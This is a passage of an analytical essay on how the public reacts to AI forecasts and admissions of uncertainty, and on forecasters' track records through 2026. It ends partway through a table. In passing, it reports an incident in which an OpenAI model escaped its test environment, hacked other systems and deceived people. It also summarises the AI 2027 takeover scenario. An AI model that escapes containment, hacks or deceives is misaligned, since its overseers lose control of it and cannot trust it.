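In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about losing jobs to AI. One group read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, in 2026. A second group read 2030 instead, a third read 2060, and a fourth saw no timeline. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining programmes, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

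The most urgent forecast, 2026, did not have the largest effect. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally increased neither concern about job loss nor support for any of the policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that didn't, but they were no more supportive of government action.

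Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a claim that AI was about to take their jobs, but this is conjecture because they didn't measure how credible participants found the forecasts. The result could also be due to chance, since one date's effect can be statistically significant and another's narrowly miss significance even when the two effects hardly differ. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison of two groups would miss a true difference of less than 0.16 standard deviations more than one time in five.

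Moving the forecast date 34 years closer made no clear difference to the policies people supported, so an AI researcher who refuses to name a year may do little to weaken the public case for regulation. But nobody in the experiment saw an expert refuse, and the people who saw no timeline had no reason to think an expert had failed to provide one. All three forecasts named a single year, so the experiment can't show whether a range would have been more believable. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to people who have to plan a budget or an investment around the date.

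### Why Americans rate AI scientists lower

Audiences already have opinions about the people who make these forecasts. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,538 to 1,716 adults, asking about climate science in November 2023 and about the other two in February 2024 and February 2025.

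Participants answered 13 questions, which Walter and colleagues grouped into five factors. The descriptions below follow the wording in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Factors Assessing Science’s Self-Presentation (FASS) survey questions*. Each factor's score is the simple average of the published results for its questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher scores are always more favourable to the scientists.

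| Factor | What the questions cover | AI scientists (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Being competent and trustworthy, and sharing the respondent's values | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Prudence | Not feeling superior, causing unintended consequences or cutting corners | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Lack of bias | Giving unbiased conclusions and overcoming human and political biases | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
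| Self-correction | Catching mistakes, taking responsibility for them and preventing fraud | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Benefit | Helping the country and people like the respondent | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

AI scientists had the lowest overall score in both years. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to the question about unintended consequences, on which AI scored 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.85 for science in general and 2.99 for climate science. That worry probably persists, since in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones.

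Unintended consequences can't be the whole explanation, though. AI scientists scored 2.97 on trustworthiness and scientists in general scored 3.56, a slightly wider gap than the one for unintended consequences.

None of the 13 questions is about admitting uncertainty, so any conclusion about it from the scores is guesswork. The low score for prudence suggests that a developer who says "I don't know what this will do" would confirm many people's suspicion that AI scientists are making something whose effects they can't foresee. A university critic or a regulator could say the same thing with less damage to their credibility, because neither is building the technology. "I don't know when AGI will arrive" also seems safer for a developer to say than "I don't know whether it will be safe", because only the second is an admission of taking a risk with other people's lives.

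On the question about feeling superior to others, AI scientists scored 2.70 and scientists in general 2.75, so people seem to think the two groups are about equally arrogant. Their complaint is about what AI does, so a modest manner wouldn't do much to repair AI scientists' reputation.

The credibility scores are more encouraging for a candid speaker. AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, only about a quarter of a point below scientists in general, but did much worse on trustworthiness. If admitting ignorance makes a speaker look a little less competent and a little more honest, it would improve AI scientists' weaker score while slightly lowering their stronger one. It is unclear whether that would outweigh the damage to their reputation for prudence.

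Credibility may also matter less to AI scientists' influence than they think. In the 2025 survey, people who thought AI science was beneficial were more likely to support federal funding for it. This link (standardised coefficient 0.31) was about twice as strong as the link between perceived credibility and support for funding (0.16). The link with perceived prudence was weaker still (0.12). These are correlations, and support for research funding is only one kind of influence.

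Dries and colleagues found that stating uncertainty gains trust from doubters but loses it among believers. On AI, a speaker can't easily tell from people's politics which of them are doubters. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists.

### Whether warnings about catastrophe change minds

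In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the views of 89 audience members before and after the event. The audience members' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, rose from 50% to 70%.

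The shift in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven bands instead of giving a number, and the median moved up one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

The audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on a book with that title. Before the talk, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the Harvard question added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Only about half of the roughly 180 people completed both surveys. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answers after a different talk, or just from being asked twice. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was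 one of the study's two authors.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are far too few to establish that such talks rarely change experts' minds, but that would be unsurprising, since the experts had probably heard the arguments before.

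Soares argued for a stark conclusion, and many listeners left with higher estimates and more confidence in them. It is unclear whether the speaker's certainty caused this change, because Kestin and Soares had no second audience that heard the same arguments from a more hesitant speaker. They also didn't ask whether people found Soares competent or honest.

Unlike the Harvard event, the three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) included a randomised comparison. The 10,800 participants, in the United States and Britain, read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, or read no headlines. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments.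 On a ten-point scale the effect was weaker, and it wasn't significant after a correction for the number of tests. Warnings can therefore slightly shift the views of people who didn't choose to hear them.

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the strongest. Trippenbach and colleagues want to build public pressure for regulation, so they had good reason to look for the most effective messages.

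Attributing a warning to a famous AI developer may not help much either. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservatives and liberals. The script for the first round argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies making AI, had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

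For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants now took the danger much more seriously. However, focus groups are small, and the script had changed in other ways too. It now acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and that candour may have helped. Still, a speaker who can describe a documented incident probably depends less on sounding certain.

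Participants in the first round also supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Menon and Zhang's participants became more worried without becoming more supportive. In both cases, people's fears did little to predict which policies they wanted.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies whether an AI developer or official admits ignorance about AI's future, though two recent studies come close.

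In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into a control group, which saw no message, and four groups that read a positive or negative message about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, positive messages raised people's expectations by about 20 points and negative ones lowered them by about 29. The choice of messenger made almost no difference. But neither messenger built or regulated AI, and the messages didn't vary in how much doubt they expressed.

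Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed some of their 500 participants only a generic disclaimer and gave others a structured explanation of the risks of chatbots. The explanation lowered trust in AI for health information (d = −0.45). If trust follows a bell curve, only about 33 in 100 people who read the explanation would trust the AI more than the typical person who saw the disclaimer. But Zhou and colleagues didn't ask about trust in the companies, and people could easily think worse of a chatbot while thinking better of a firm that was frank about its faults.

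A direct test could use a short news story in which a legislator asks someone when AGI will arrive. Researchers would randomly vary the person's job (head of an AI company, university scientist or government official) and their answer.

| Answer | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| "2035." | Provides the baseline |
| "2035, with an 80% chance that it comes between 2029 and 2060." | Whether a very wide range costs trust |
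| "Around 2035, though it could be sooner or later." | Whether vague doubt does worse than a range |
| "I have no date to give you." | Whether declining to forecast costs more than hedging |
| "I have no date to give you, because it depends on techniques nobody has invented." | Whether an explanation reduces that cost |

The stories should otherwise match in length and difficulty, and the baseline should contain no hedges such as "about" or "maybe", which spoiled many of the earlier trust experiments. Before reading, participants would say when they expect AGI and whether they think any expert could know. Afterwards, they would rate the speaker's competence and honesty separately, to measure credibility. To measure influence, they would give their own date again and say which policies they support and whether they would share the story.

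In Backus and Little's model, saying "I don't know" damages a speaker's credibility less when the listener thinks the question is unanswerable. A refusal that explains why the question can't be answered should therefore do less damage than one that doesn't, provided that people believe the explanation. They may believe it more readily from a scientist than from a company head.

The experiment would have to be large. In a meta-analysis, Guo and colleagues found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two answers, researchers would need about 1,570 people per answer, or 7,850 for all five answers. Even then, they could reliably detect a difference in an answer's effect between two kinds of speaker only if it was at least about a quarter of a standard deviation.

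A follow-up could test how a failed forecast affects the speaker's credibility. The speaker would also predict whether an AI system will pass a particular test within two months, with or without admitting doubt. Once the result was known, researchers would contact participants again and remind only half of them what the speaker had said. That would show whether admitting doubt early protects a speaker even after the audience has had time to forget it.

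Invented speakers have no reputation to lose, and it would be wrong to attribute invented statements to real people. Researchers could avoid both problems by using Hinton's public statements. They could show some people only his estimate of AI risk and others the same estimate with his warning that such figures are wild guesses. They could run the same test on legislators' staff and professional investors, who may react differently from the public.

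## Track records in AI forecasting and who gets the audience

Listeners who can't judge a prediction of when AGI will arrive can still check how the speaker's earlier AI forecasts turned out. Few forecasts could be checked until 2025 and 2026, when many reached their target dates. Most forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the group with the best general record of accuracy was among the furthest off.

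### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. Others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since been resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

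| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters did much worse than specialists on these AI questions, yet the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters did better than specialists on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists, so both groups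 were too optimistic. Specialists apparently expected fast progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. Someone who usually expects little change will do well on these questions but badly on AI test scores, which have changed a great deal. A good record in geopolitics is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

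The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and how large a long-term risk they saw. Accuracy so far would therefore give a legislator little help in deciding whose risk estimate to trust.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Some of the panel's forecasts reached governments in February 2026 through the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), including one for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Experts thought AI was as likely as not to solve 55% of them by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated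 it* (2026) that AI was solving 94% by September 2026, well above their forecast for 2030.

The panel's members have since raised their expectations, but progress has still been faster than they forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they forecast AI's *time horizon*, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

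Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, and their median date for AGI (2047) is now slightly earlier than the experts' (2050). Good forecasters should revise after a bad miss, but doing so doesn't improve their earlier record.

A more enthusiastic group did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made about a year ahead on the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or its posts on X, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

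| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, research tasks in machine learning (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
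| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters came close on most of the tests, but they predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. The last error is a reason for caution when people who worry about AI predict how the public will respond to their warnings.

Within this group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, which is evidence against the idea that people who expect AGI soon understand AI better. As with risk numbers, a good record over one year did not support either side of the argument about the long run. The group may also have done well partly because a year leaves less time for a trend to change.

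Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, ranked the groups' forecasts in October 2026. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, and only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, though slightly. Someone who expected what company leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

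The ranking is informal, and company leaders seldom attach probabilities to their claims, so nobody can score them the same way as the panel. Todd also had an interest in the result, having been accused of falling for industry hype. However, Todd's own forecasts are criticized too, since two of the five formal ones missed, both because they were much too slow. The pattern also predates this episode. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

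Forecasters were better at predicting what AI would not yet do. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Forecasters mainly underestimated what AI can do and how much money its developers earn.

### A late median and a narrow range

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. The list has seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by AI agents to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

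By the autumn of 2026, AI had also solved ten of the 49 open problems in a separate FrontierMath collection, five of them without human help, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI's results in mathematics.

The researchers' median forecast of 2054 was 28 years late, but a late median is a different error from too narrow a range. A median of 2054 leaves a 50% chance that the event comes earlier. A researcher who spread that 50% widely, with a fair amount on the next few years, had allowed for 2026 as an unlikely outcome. A researcher who was nearly certain that nothing would happen before 2040 had all but ruled it out.

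Statisticians can separate the two cases by scoring the ranges. The score for an 80% range is its width in years plus ten points for every year by which the event falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The ten is 2 divided by 0.2, the probability left outside the range. With that penalty, forecasters do best on average by giving the range they really believe. The four invented forecasts below, dated December 2024, are scored against an event in 2026.

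| 80% range | Median | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 to 2070 | 2054 | 30 | 140 | 170 |
| 2026 to 2100 | 2054 | 74 | 0 | 74 |
| 2025 to 2032 | 2027 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2025 only | 2025 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first two forecasters both gave a median of 2054, so a reporter who asked each for a single year would have printed the same story about both. The one who admitted more ignorance scored less than half as many points as the other. The third did best by predicting an early date with reasonable uncertainty. The fourth was wrong by only one year and so still beat the first two.

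The last row has a real counterpart in *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts marked true or false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model from OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The collection correctly marks this forecast false, since it missed by about nine months.

A survey median can't show which of the first two forecasters the researchers resembled. The expert panel's answers are more informative because its members gave probabilities for several dates. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a Millennium solution, by AI or with substantial help from AI, a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The solution came early enough to fall within that first 10%. A calibrated forecaster should see a result that early one time in ten, so this single case is weak evidence that the range was too narrow.

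Repeated misses in the same direction are a better reason. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' would imply about 1 in 500. But the results weren't independent, because faster AI progress would make all four more likely. The superforecasters probably missed that every question depended on this one large unknown. A forecaster who makes that mistake needs to widen the range of their forecast as well as move its date earlier.

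Todd gives his own forecasts as an example. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to its earlier rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. A date in the middle is unlikely in either case. Saying "either soon, if the fast trend holds, or a good deal later, if it doesn't" would have conveyed the uncertainty better.

Averages over many experts can hide as much as a single year does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts on the panel were at 81% for a Millennium solution by 2040, and another quarter were at only 30%. The panel's median of 60%, which sounds mildly optimistic, reflects the view of hardly anyone in those two groups.

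News reports that say "experts expect AGI by 2050" would make the panel sound surer than it is. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held all these views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the chance reaches 50% around 2057.

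Even careful readers have misread the panel's numbers. After the project's launch, commenters on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that its report had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panel members would later say that events most resembled the rapid scenario. A forecaster could expect 23% of colleagues to say so and still think the scenario almost impossible. The institute changed the wording after the comments.

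Another weakness of the researcher surveys is that their estimates of both dates and risks depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In an earlier round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. Respondents whose forecasts for mathematics were decades too late may also be too calm about such risks, if danger grows with ability, or may be wrong about them in some unrelated way, and their record isn't enough to tell which.

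### Scoring people who answer 50% or nothing

Probabilities for a single event need a different score. A common one is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is again better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the specialists' 8.6% scores about 0.84. Someone who didn't know and said 50% would have scored 0.25, far better than either group, while someone who declined to forecast would have no score.

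Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster can score better than someone who professes ignorance, even though professing ignorance looks like the winning strategy from that one question. Anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens. If a calibrated forecaster answers ten questions with 80% and ten with 20%, eight of the first ten events happen and two of the second ten. Sixteen forecasts are then off by 0.2, for a score of 0.04 each, and four are off by 0.8, for 0.64 each. The average is (16 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 20 = 0.16.

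A calibrated forecaster who says *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and less for every other value. A calibrated forecaster therefore beats someone who always says 50%, unless the forecaster also says 50% on every question.

Squared error also penalizes overconfidence quite lightly. When a forecaster gives an event a 2.3% chance, they score about 0.25 better than someone who said 50% if it doesn't happen, and about 0.70 worse if it does. The forecaster stays ahead overall as long as such events happen less than about 26% of the time, which is more than eleven times the forecast rate. Superforecasters could therefore be badly overconfident about AI and still finish the tournament with a respectable average.

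Answering 50% to every question about dates produces nonsense. A researcher who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 has unintentionally claimed that it can't arrive in the 70 years between, which nobody who is merely unsure believes. A researcher who wants to admit ignorance about a date honestly has to give a wider range the less they know, or give no forecast.

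Someone who gives no forecast avoids the 0.95 score but builds no track record. A scoring rule therefore can't help the legislator in Backus and Little's model, who wants to tell good experts who decline to forecast from bad experts who decline. In a contest that ranks people by their average score, a competitor can even game the ranking by answering only the easy questions.

### Company heads and the things they control

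How accurate company heads appear depends on how their predictions are counted. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks well-known predictions as hits or misses. By September 2026, it had settled five, and only one was a hit. Three of the four misses came from company heads. Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

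Todd's verdict that such people were only a little too optimistic is consistent with this. A claim that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger, but Todd considers it a good forecast compared with those of people who were decades late. The ledger also contains only five predictions, and they are the loudest ones, which may not be typical. Somebody deciding what to prepare for should care more about the size of the error than whether a deadline passed, but the deadline may matter more for a forecaster's reputation.

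Company heads also have a motive to exaggerate, whatever their record. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* called them "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines because they compete for investment, and compared them to tobacco executives discussing the safety of tobacco. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s milder suggestion that marketing may partly explain the boldest predictions. This motive is a reason to expect exaggeration, but in this period the people without it made larger errors by underestimating progress.

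A subtler objection is that company heads were nearly right because they control part of what they forecast. They decide how many chips to buy, which abilities to train for and when to release a model. If the head of a laboratory says that AI will win a mathematics medal next year and assigns a team to it, the statement is partly a plan, and getting it right shows less foresight than correctly predicting something outside the laboratory's control.

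People easily confuse control over an outcome with inside knowledge about it. Company heads see results from models that the public won't see for months, which helps them forecast what will happen but doesn't change it. A forecaster with better information deserves more belief, even if they aren't more skilled.

If control explained most of their accuracy, company heads should do best on events inside their laboratories and worst on events that depend on other people. Two of their wrong forecasts fit this pattern, because employers decide whether agents join the workforce and programmers elsewhere largely decide whether AI writes most code. Their only correct forecast, gold at the Olympiad, also fits, because laboratories could aim for it directly. Musk's wrong forecast doesn't fit, because building a machine smarter than any human was the laboratories' own work. These few cases mildly support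 the objection.

Outsiders' forecasts provide stronger evidence against the idea that control over AI development explains accurate predictions. The 421 people in Epoch's survey had no such control, yet their median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. The scenario *AI 2027* also came from outside the companies, and *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, later revised to 75%. Like company heads, these outsiders were willing to assume that fast progress would continue. That assumption was right in 2025 and 2026, and it explains the results better than control does. But it could fail in any future year, and someone who always predicts that advances will come soon will look foresighted whenever progress happens to speed up.

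How much the objection matters depends on what the listener wants. A ministry planner can use a forecast that is partly a plan, just as a passenger can use a railway's timetable. A legislator choosing whom to trust on questions outside the company's control should give the record less weight. Buying chips on schedule doesn't teach anyone how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a company head who was nearly right about test scores gains little authority on that risk.

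### Fame and accuracy

None of these records seems to have decided whom people listened to at the time. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would pass more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025. When two people with reasonable records disagree, the audience has to choose between them in some other way until the result is known.

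The best-known evidence on how audiences choose forecasters comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also helps run the expert panel on AI, collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate and more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

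Tetlock attributed this to differences in how experts think. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea and sound sure of it, while "foxes" draw on many ideas, qualify their claims and change their minds. Foxes forecast better, but hedgehogs make livelier television guests. The finding is a correlation, so fame may also make experts overconfident, as those who have to defend a public position stop listening to objections.

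Todd's ranking of AI forecasters does not fit Tetlock's pattern, in which the most famous forecasters are the least accurate. Company heads are far better known than superforecasters, and their forecasts came closer. One likely reason is that people who expect little change tend to do well on political questions, but AI has changed a lot. Another is that heads of AI companies are famous for running them, whatever they think, whereas a political pundit's fame may depend on bold opinions. It is also possible that forecasters who rely on one big idea, whom Tetlock calls hedgehogs, have just been lucky with AI. For several years, the people who most trusted the idea that more computing power makes AI better have outscored people who weighed it against many others.

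Tetlock's finding is still a reason to be wary of commentators who are famous for their forecasts. It doesn't show that admitting uncertainty keeps an expert obscure, because foxes and hedgehogs differ in more than how much they hedge. Researchers would have to isolate the effect of the wording to show that.

### What people pass on

The largest study of the subject, *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024), examined posts about scientific findings on Twitter, now X. The researchers collected posts from late 2017 to early 2023 that contained phrases such as "study shows" or "new paper", and used a language model to rate how uncertain each one sounded. Their main analysis compared the wording of about 2.16 million posts by 888,352 users with how often other people shared them.

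Stavrova and colleagues found that users whose posts sounded one standard deviation more uncertain than average got about 10% fewer shares. Cautious people might differ in other ways that explain this gap, perhaps by writing about duller subjects, so the researchers also compared posts by the same user. Among these, posts that sounded one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer shares.

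The effect is small, though larger than that of some features thought to make posts spread. Posts with one standard deviation more moral and emotional language, for example, got only 1.6% more shares. Follower count mattered far more, as one standard deviation more followers, about 723,000 people, went with 66% more shares. A celebrity who hedges would therefore still get more shares than an unknown researcher who sounds certain.

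These comparisons can't prove that the wording caused the difference, because shaky findings may be both worded more tentatively and less interesting. Stavrova and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 292 people. They had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version of each of ten real posts. One original post reported that a probiotic "may increase" protein absorption. In the certain version, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" the effect, and in the uncertain one, the probiotic "might potentially" have it. Each participant saw five certain and five uncertain posts, but never both versions of the same post.

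Participants were less willing to share the uncertain versions (*d* = 0.22). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 41 in 100 uncertain posts would be rated above the typical certain one. Participants also trusted the uncertain messages less, by a wider margin (*d* = 0.39), and expected the uncertain posts to be less useful and less interesting to their followers.

The experiment probably exaggerates the penalty for ordinary hedging. On the language model's scale, the uncertain versions averaged 5.19, compared with 3.33 for real posts. That is about three and a half standard deviations above the average and close to the score of the most uncertain post in the collection, so few AI researchers hedge that heavily. The certain versions scored about the same as an average real post, so by this measure the experiment compared normal wording with extreme hedging.

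The study also tested words such as "might" and "suggests", but not numeric ranges or probabilities. A post that gives AGI "an 80% chance of arriving between 2029 and 2060" expresses much uncertainty without any of those words. In the earlier trust experiments, ranges damaged trust much less than vague sentences did, and the same may be true of sharing.

Expressing uncertainty can go with higher approval but smaller reach. Stavrova and colleagues cite research in which members of the US House of Representatives who expressed uncertainty in debates had higher public approval. They also cite a study of comments on *New York Times* articles, in which readers recommended uncertain comments less. Hedging a forecast may therefore be more useful to an official who needs to keep the public's trust than to a campaigner who needs an audience.

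One case from AI suggests that a striking claim from a striking source can spread widely without sounding certain. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post gives no probability and says only "could", yet it had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprinted it. Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press to sound sensible. Readers may have cared more that an insider had resigned than about how sure he was.

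The other case is the researcher survey, whose first round, in 2016, became the 16th most discussed paper in the world the following year, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It pooled the guesses of researchers who disagreed with each other, rather than presenting one person's bold forecast.

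## What happened to forecasters who named dates

In spring 2025, two forecasts gave a year for the arrival of AI that could match or beat the best human experts. In March, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, and in April, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. Neither date has fully passed, but more than a year and a half of reactions show how audiences treated forecasters who named a date and then revised it.

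### A scenario with a year in its title

Kokotajlo already had a reputation to lose. In 2021 he published a blog post predicting how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the scenario's co-writers, describes how well those predictions held up. He foresaw that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, but he expected this in 2024 and it happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that never came. OpenAI later hired him, and he left in 2024 after a public split with the company.

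In *AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better agents that speed it up further. This feedback loop, called an *intelligence explosion*, takes AI past human ability in mid-2027 and to superintelligence, far beyond any human, by early 2028. If the AI has the wrong goals, it could turn on humanity as early as 2030.

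The team behind AI 2027 thought that events would probably move more slowly than in their scenario. Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 40%. He still considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record, had a median of 2031. The launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", admitted that the team had kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". It suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

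The authors had stated their uncertainty from the start, partly in numbers. But the title contained only the year, and many more people would see the title than the launch post.

### A change of two and a half years, reported as seven

The table shows the two forecasters' medians for AGI, by which they mean AI that matches top human experts.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
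|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
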